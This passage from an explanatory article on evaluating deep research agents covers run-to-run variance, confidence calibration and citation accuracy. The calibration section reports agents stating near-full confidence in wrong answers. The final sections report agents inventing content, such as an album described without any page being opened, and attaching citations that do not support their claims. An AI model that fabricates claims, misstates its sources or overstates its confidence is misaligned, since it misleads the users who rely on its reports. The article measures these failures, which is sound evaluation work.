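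The study also deliberately made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%. Most models coped well with these failures, but rewording the instructions without changing their meaning caused more trouble. The models' ability to cope with failed calls slightly weakens the argument for training on the live web to teach agents to handle failed requests. This result may not apply to small open agents, since the study tested commercial models.

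Some inconsistency between runs comes from the search engine. Shao and colleagues sent identical queries to a live search service almost simultaneously and got noticeably different results, and the differences grew when they waited a week. *TaxoBench* (2026), which tests how well agents organise research papers, ran each model three times. Scores hardly varied when every run used the same papers, but varied more when the agents had to find the papers themselves. A fixed search engine removes only this source of variation, because the model's own choices still differ from run to run.

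Long reports vary much more than short answers. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) gave one commercial agent the same prompt ten times and compared each pair of reports by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items in both reports divided by the number in either. The median overlap was about 0.12 for the organisations, people and other entities they mentioned, and just over 0.01 for their citations. If each report had 50 citations, a typical pair would share about one.

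Two reports with low overlap can both be right, because many pages can support the same fact. But new entities were still appearing in the tenth report, so a single report on that topic was far from a complete survey. The experiment covers only one agent and one prompt, and a narrower question would probably give more stable results.

### Can users trust an agent's confidence?

OpenResearcher's agent gave 92% confidence to both its wrong answer about Céline Dion and its correct answer to a question about the songwriter Roger Miller. A user who accepted only answers with confidence above 90% would have accepted the Céline Dion answer and rejected the Tyler, The Creator answer.

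The usual measure of calibration error sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar y_b - \bar c_b\big|$$

Group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ answers, with average accuracy $\bar y_b$ and average confidence $\bar c_b$. Suppose an agent gives 60 answers with 95% confidence and gets 36 right, and gives 40 answers with 55% confidence and gets 14 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 35 and 20 points, so the calibration error is $0.6 \times 35 + 0.4 \times 20 = 29$ points.

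Searching the web seems to make models overconfident. *Look It Up* (2025) compared models with and without web search and found that search raised their accuracy but worsened their calibration. For GPT-5-mini, both measures of calibration error rose from about 0.1 to about 0.3. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. A search nearly always returns something, and the model treats getting results as support for its answer, whereas a program the model writes may crash, which is a sign that something is wrong.

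Confidence can still help rank answers. *BrowseConf* (2025) found that on BrowseComp, answers with 90–94% confidence were right at most 53% of the time, but accuracy was close to zero below 70% confidence and more than twice the overall average above 95%. A user could therefore retry only the low-confidence answers, though this would not have caught the Céline Dion mistake.

Newer models are often better calibrated, but not always. Hsu and colleagues tested the following models on BrowseComp-Plus in spring 2026, all with the same tools.

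| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5 | 74.6 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.4 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.5 | 6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.8 | 10.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.8 | 17.3 |

All of these have a lower error than OpenAI's older o3, which had an error of 32.7 with its best retriever in the original test. GPT-5.5 is the most accurate but has the second-highest error in the table. An equally accurate agent that reported 99% confidence in every answer would have an error of 15.9, so GPT-5.5 may be reporting almost full confidence in nearly every answer.

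An agent's confidence can be well calibrated and still not help anyone decide which answers to check. For example, an agent that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure discrimination separately, as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Recent models were better calibrated on both of the tests they used, but on GAIA, the test closer to web research, the models' discrimination had not noticeably improved and was worse in some of the newest ones.

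### Unsupported claims and citations in reports

A report can fail in more ways than a short answer. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, from OPPO, sorts the failures in about 1,000 reports into 14 types. Five language models proposed the categories, and human experts refined them.

| Stage | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 28.1% | Shallow analysis (11.1%), misunderstanding the request (10.6%) |
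| Retrieval | 33.1% | Gathering too little information (16.3%), failing to verify it (8.7%) |
| Writing | 38.8% | Fabricated content (19.0%), departing from the required content or format (10.7%) |

The table's percentages are shares of all the failures found, so the 19% for fabrication is not the share of reports that contain it. The team calls this type "strategic content fabrication", but its reports show only that the claims lack support, not whether the agent used a strategy. Fabrication tended to occur with insufficient retrieval. The agent that invented an album for Tyler, The Creator without opening a page fits this pattern.

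Four experts checked Gemini 2.5 Flash's classifications for two agents, and the agreement scores averaged 0.82 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect. That is good agreement on the three stages, but the check doesn't establish how reliable the 14 finer categories are.

Citations should help readers catch unsupported claims, but many don't support the text they accompany. In the OPPO team's tests, 66% of the citations by OpenAI's o3 Deep Research were accurate, compared with 57% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research and 18% for Tongyi DeepResearch, which averaged fewer than three supported citations per report. Perplexity's score of 5% is hard to believe, because the team also counted 29 supported citations in its average report, which would imply more than 500 citations per report. The checking program may have been unable to read many of Perplexity's sources.

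Results on other tests are better but vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites earlier figures of 78% for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search on the original DeepResearch Bench. On DRACO, a test based on real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tasks and grading methods differ, so these numbers can't be used to rank the agents. The 2026 paper also separates two faults that an overall score can hide: a citation may lead to a page that doesn't exist, or to a real page that doesn't support the claim. A program can easily check for the first fault, but a person or another model has to read the page to find the second.

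When several agents share the work, errors can occur well before the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced unsupported claims through three open systems where agents pass findings to one another. The system with the smaller model invented claims at every stage. In the two with stronger models, the subordinate agents' main problem was inventing claims, while the orchestrator, which directs them, erred mostly by attaching the wrong citations. A better citation check at the end would help with the orchestrator's mistakes, but an invented claim needs to be caught when an agent first reports it, while the supposed source page is still available.
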